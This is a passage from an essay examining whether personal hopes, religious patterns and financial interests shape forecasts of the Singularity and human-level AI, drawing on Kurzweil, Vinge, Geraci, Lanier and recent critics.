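| Bostrom | 1973 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | 60 |
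| Yudkowsky | 1979 | Computers match people, 2021 or 2035 | 42 or 56 |

If everyone lives to 100, all these dates fall within the writers' lifetimes. If everyone lives to 70, only Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's certainly do, and they come at least ten years before the end. Vinge's range includes 70, but it is wide enough to suit almost any lifespan. (He died in March 2024, at 79, with more than six years of it left.)

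Sotala ran a better test on the prediction database that he and Armstrong had analysed. He assumed a life expectancy of 80 and measured how far each predicted date for AI was from the predictor's expected death. Armstrong reported in *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that only 6 of 37 predictions (16 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. The predictions ranged from 41 years before it to 184 years after.

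Sotala's figures may also explain why the anecdote is easy to believe. The median predicted date fell just two years after the forecaster's expected death. The two dates would be close even if nobody had been thinking about death, because the median prediction in the database put AI about thirty years ahead, and a forecaster aged 50 who expects to live to 80 also has thirty years left.

The forecasters' ages can help distinguish between the two explanations. If people placed AI at the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old would put it about fifty years ahead and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and the predicted number of years until AI would have a correlation close to −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation in the predictions.

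Both tests used predictions of human-level AI, while Maes had looked at uploading. AI Impacts points out that the effect might still exist for uploading or the Singularity, because those could save the predictor's life. Nobody has tested this on a proper sample. Kelly also gave an explanation that doesn't involve hope. He suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they place whatever they can imagine before it. The lack of correlation counts against that explanation too.

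AI Impacts took the result as evidence that wishful thinking does not strongly influence predictions of AI, and suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good also expect it sooner. Some people who fear AI also expect it soon, presumably not out of wishful thinking. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance of that above 10 per cent.

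### Kurzweil's father

The best evidence of a personal motive is Kurzweil's own account. His father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970 at 57, when Kurzweil was 22. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the astrophysicist Adam Becker's book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, reports that Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to this loss. He has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He hopes an AI will combine them with DNA from his father's grave and the memories of people who knew him to produce a re-creation Kurzweil can talk to.

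Kurzweil also expects to survive. He predicts that by 2029 medicine will add a year to careful people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes, so 2029 matters more to him personally than 2045.

Knowing his motive does not show which of his predictions to trust. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. He had the same motive in 2009, when he said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, but it could not. His forecasts have done worse in biology than in software, perhaps because hope affected the dates he cared about most. But medical research is also slower, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

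Becker also makes arguments that do not depend on the motive. For example, he argues that Kurzweil's list of milestones leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the accelerating pattern. Karpf, in *Book Review*, admires the chapter for its generosity to Kurzweil as a person and for its attack on his use of Moore's law, though only the attack is relevant to whether the 2045 date is right.

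### Comparisons with religion

People in the movement noticed early that it resembled religion. In an afterword to his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in transcendental events was mixing with objective evidence of an approaching Singularity. Broderick regretted that the dates came so close to those of "the superstitious".

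If excitement about the year 2000 had produced the forecasts, they should have clustered around that year and lost their appeal once it passed. Vinge's window did not begin until 2005, the year Kurzweil published his date of 2045.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who shared many of the movement's hopes, was more worried about how the idea affected people's thinking. In a comment that Broderick quoted in Hanson's 1998 discussion, he said the most dangerous version of the Singularity was the one in which people turn into something completely unknowable. In his view, this version was so overwhelming that discussion tended to stop there, much as believers stop at "the Will of God", and it left many people feeling helpless.

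In the same discussion, the science fiction writer David Brin described the history of these hopes. He wrote that people had long sought a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline, and that in the last century some had begun to seek it through knowledge and skill. He called this newer approach "techno-transcendentalism". His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, the promise of nuclear electricity too cheap to meter, and the space colonies that enthusiasts planned in the 1970s.

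Brin's sketch was only a few paragraphs long, and he chose movements that had disappointed their followers. Someone who listed vaccination and electric light would give a different impression of technological hope. Brin thought a Singularity very likely. "The alternative is simply too awful to accept," he wrote, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that civilisation had to become wiser or perish. He was treating a good reason to want a Singularity as a reason to expect one, just after warning readers about this kind of thinking.

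In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attributed six linked beliefs to his own friends and colleagues, and called them "cybernetic totalism". One is that people are nothing more than patterns of information. The last is an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, in which computers become masters of matter and life in perhaps 2020. Lanier compared this with the historical predestination in Marxism. He did not survey anyone, so the essay is an insider's testimony. In his reply on Edge, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil accepted at least one of Lanier's objections, that subjective experience is real and important.

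Lanier made a technical objection separate from his account of the believers. He wrote that they confused ideal computers with real ones, which break down in ways people can't always explain, and that people had shown no sign of being able to write software that could design its own successors. Later events could test this objection because it concerns machines, and the success of trained networks is partly evidence against it.

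Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the texts more closely. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular books about robots and AI. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) compared works such as the Book of Revelation with his principal texts, two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. In the modern versions, the body is a burden because it learns slowly and dies, the new world is virtual, and people enter it by uploading their minds. Evolution guarantees the outcome, as God's plan did in the older versions. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them.

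Geraci used Japan to show that robotics can develop without this story. In Shinto, objects as well as people can have sacred power, and Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. People could treat a robot as part of a sacred world without expecting it to replace that world.

The parallels are convincing for Kurzweil, who has called his work a "spiritual quest", but they fit others less well. Kevin Warwick, one of the secondary authors Geraci discusses, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Vinge, who is not among the principal authors, thought humanity might go extinct. Almost any promise of a much better world coming soon, including many political promises, will also match part of the pattern.

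Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on superintelligence, nanotechnology and cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them). The writers had three different ideas of what would carry humanity into a posthuman future: individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves, markets that organise knowledge, or a rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. Taillandier connects all three with attempts to rethink liberalism after the Second World War. The Extropians fit this account well, since they promised in the first issue of their magazine to cover libertarian economics and "spontaneous orders" alongside AI.

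She and Geraci can both be right, because a writer can take hopes from one tradition and politics from another. But neither tradition explains why a writer would choose 2029 over 2079.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked in 2012 whether the promise of immortality as software was science or faith. The promise assumes that a person is a pattern that a computer could run. The main difficulty she raised is that a computer that can run one copy of a person can run two, and they can't both be that person. Making only one copy doesn't solve the problem, because that copy has no better claim to be the person than any other copy would have had.

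Proudfoot explained the promise's appeal with terror management theory, the psychological idea that people control their fear of death by holding on to beliefs that offer some kind of survival. She added that this explanation falsifies neither the Singularity hypothesis nor the claims of religion. Her argument about copies doesn't affect the predicted date either. If she is right, superhuman machines could still arrive in 2029, but they could not bring back Kurzweil's father.

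Recent critics have applied the comparison to AI companies. Gilman borrows from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final judgement of history in this world. Kelly told Gilman that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". This fairly describes much public argument, but some of the earliest participants, such as More with his "Surge", did expect something in between.

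### Books, shares and regulation

Forecasters can also benefit financially and professionally. Kurzweil's books have been bestsellers. In 2008 he co-founded Singularity University with funding from Google and other Silicon Valley firms, and in 2012 Google hired him as a director of engineering. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was also a surprise bestseller.

The idea is older than any of these rewards. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", mathematicians use one machine brain to help design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human can understand the result. Commercial interest better explains why the idea has spread so widely in the 2020s than why anyone thought of it.

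The money at stake is now far larger than book royalties. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) says that when Musk's SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, a major part of its pitch depended on the claim that the industry was about to create AGI or superintelligence. Three months later the company was still worth more than $2 trillion. Musk had announced the Singularity five months before the sale. He had an enormous stake in people believing him, though this doesn't prove he made the announcement to sell shares.

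Such announcements can also influence regulation. Maréchal complains that mainstream discussion treats the transformation as a settled fact that people can only adapt to. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only ones who can keep everyone safe from it. A government that accepted both claims would have little reason to stop the leading companies and some reason to protect them from rivals.

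In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) says these visions are about "oligarchic power". In a later article, which Religion News Service quotes, he writes that people who predict disaster "serve the same interests" as people who expect AI to solve every problem. Both groups may have this effect, since both make the technology sound immensely powerful. But if hopeful and fearful forecasts both serve the companies, the companies' interest can't explain why a person makes one rather than the other. Coxon also gave up a job at one of those companies before making his forecast.

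A personal stake in a claim affects how far to trust someone's word, since an executive who gains from an announcement might make it even if it were untrue. But anyone can rerun the check on a computer-verified proof, whoever paid for the research. The hardest claims to judge are those about unreleased models or the pace of research inside a company, because outsiders often have to rely on people who gain from being believed.

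### Vinge on his own bias

In his 1998 reply to Brin, Vinge conceded much of the psychological criticism. He suspected that he had entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He wrote that any thinker who denies having a bias is "at least self-deceiving".

Yudkowsky had argued in the same discussion that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wanted to say "Yes, yes!" but noticed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He added that sometimes they are true, and that people would have to watch events and compare them with the scenarios they had imagined.

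The right reply to all the studies of motive is that rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake, which philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A patient who desperately wants to recover may still recover. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, the critics would be wrong too, since Becker also sells books and people who dislike Silicon Valley's politics may want its forecasts to fail.

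A dated forecast can also be tested when it is openly a sales pitch. Musk has said that "Money won't matter in 2036." Sam Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, reads this as a religious vision from a master salesman rather than an economic prediction. The claim may well be a religious vision, but it names a year, so people can check in 2036 whether they still need money.

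A forecaster's motives deserve more attention where he had a free choice. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on a billionfold threshold that he did not explain, so it is fair to ask whether he chose it to get a date he liked. But a lower threshold would have given an earlier date, and Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, had good reason to choose one if he wanted to be sure of seeing the Singularity.
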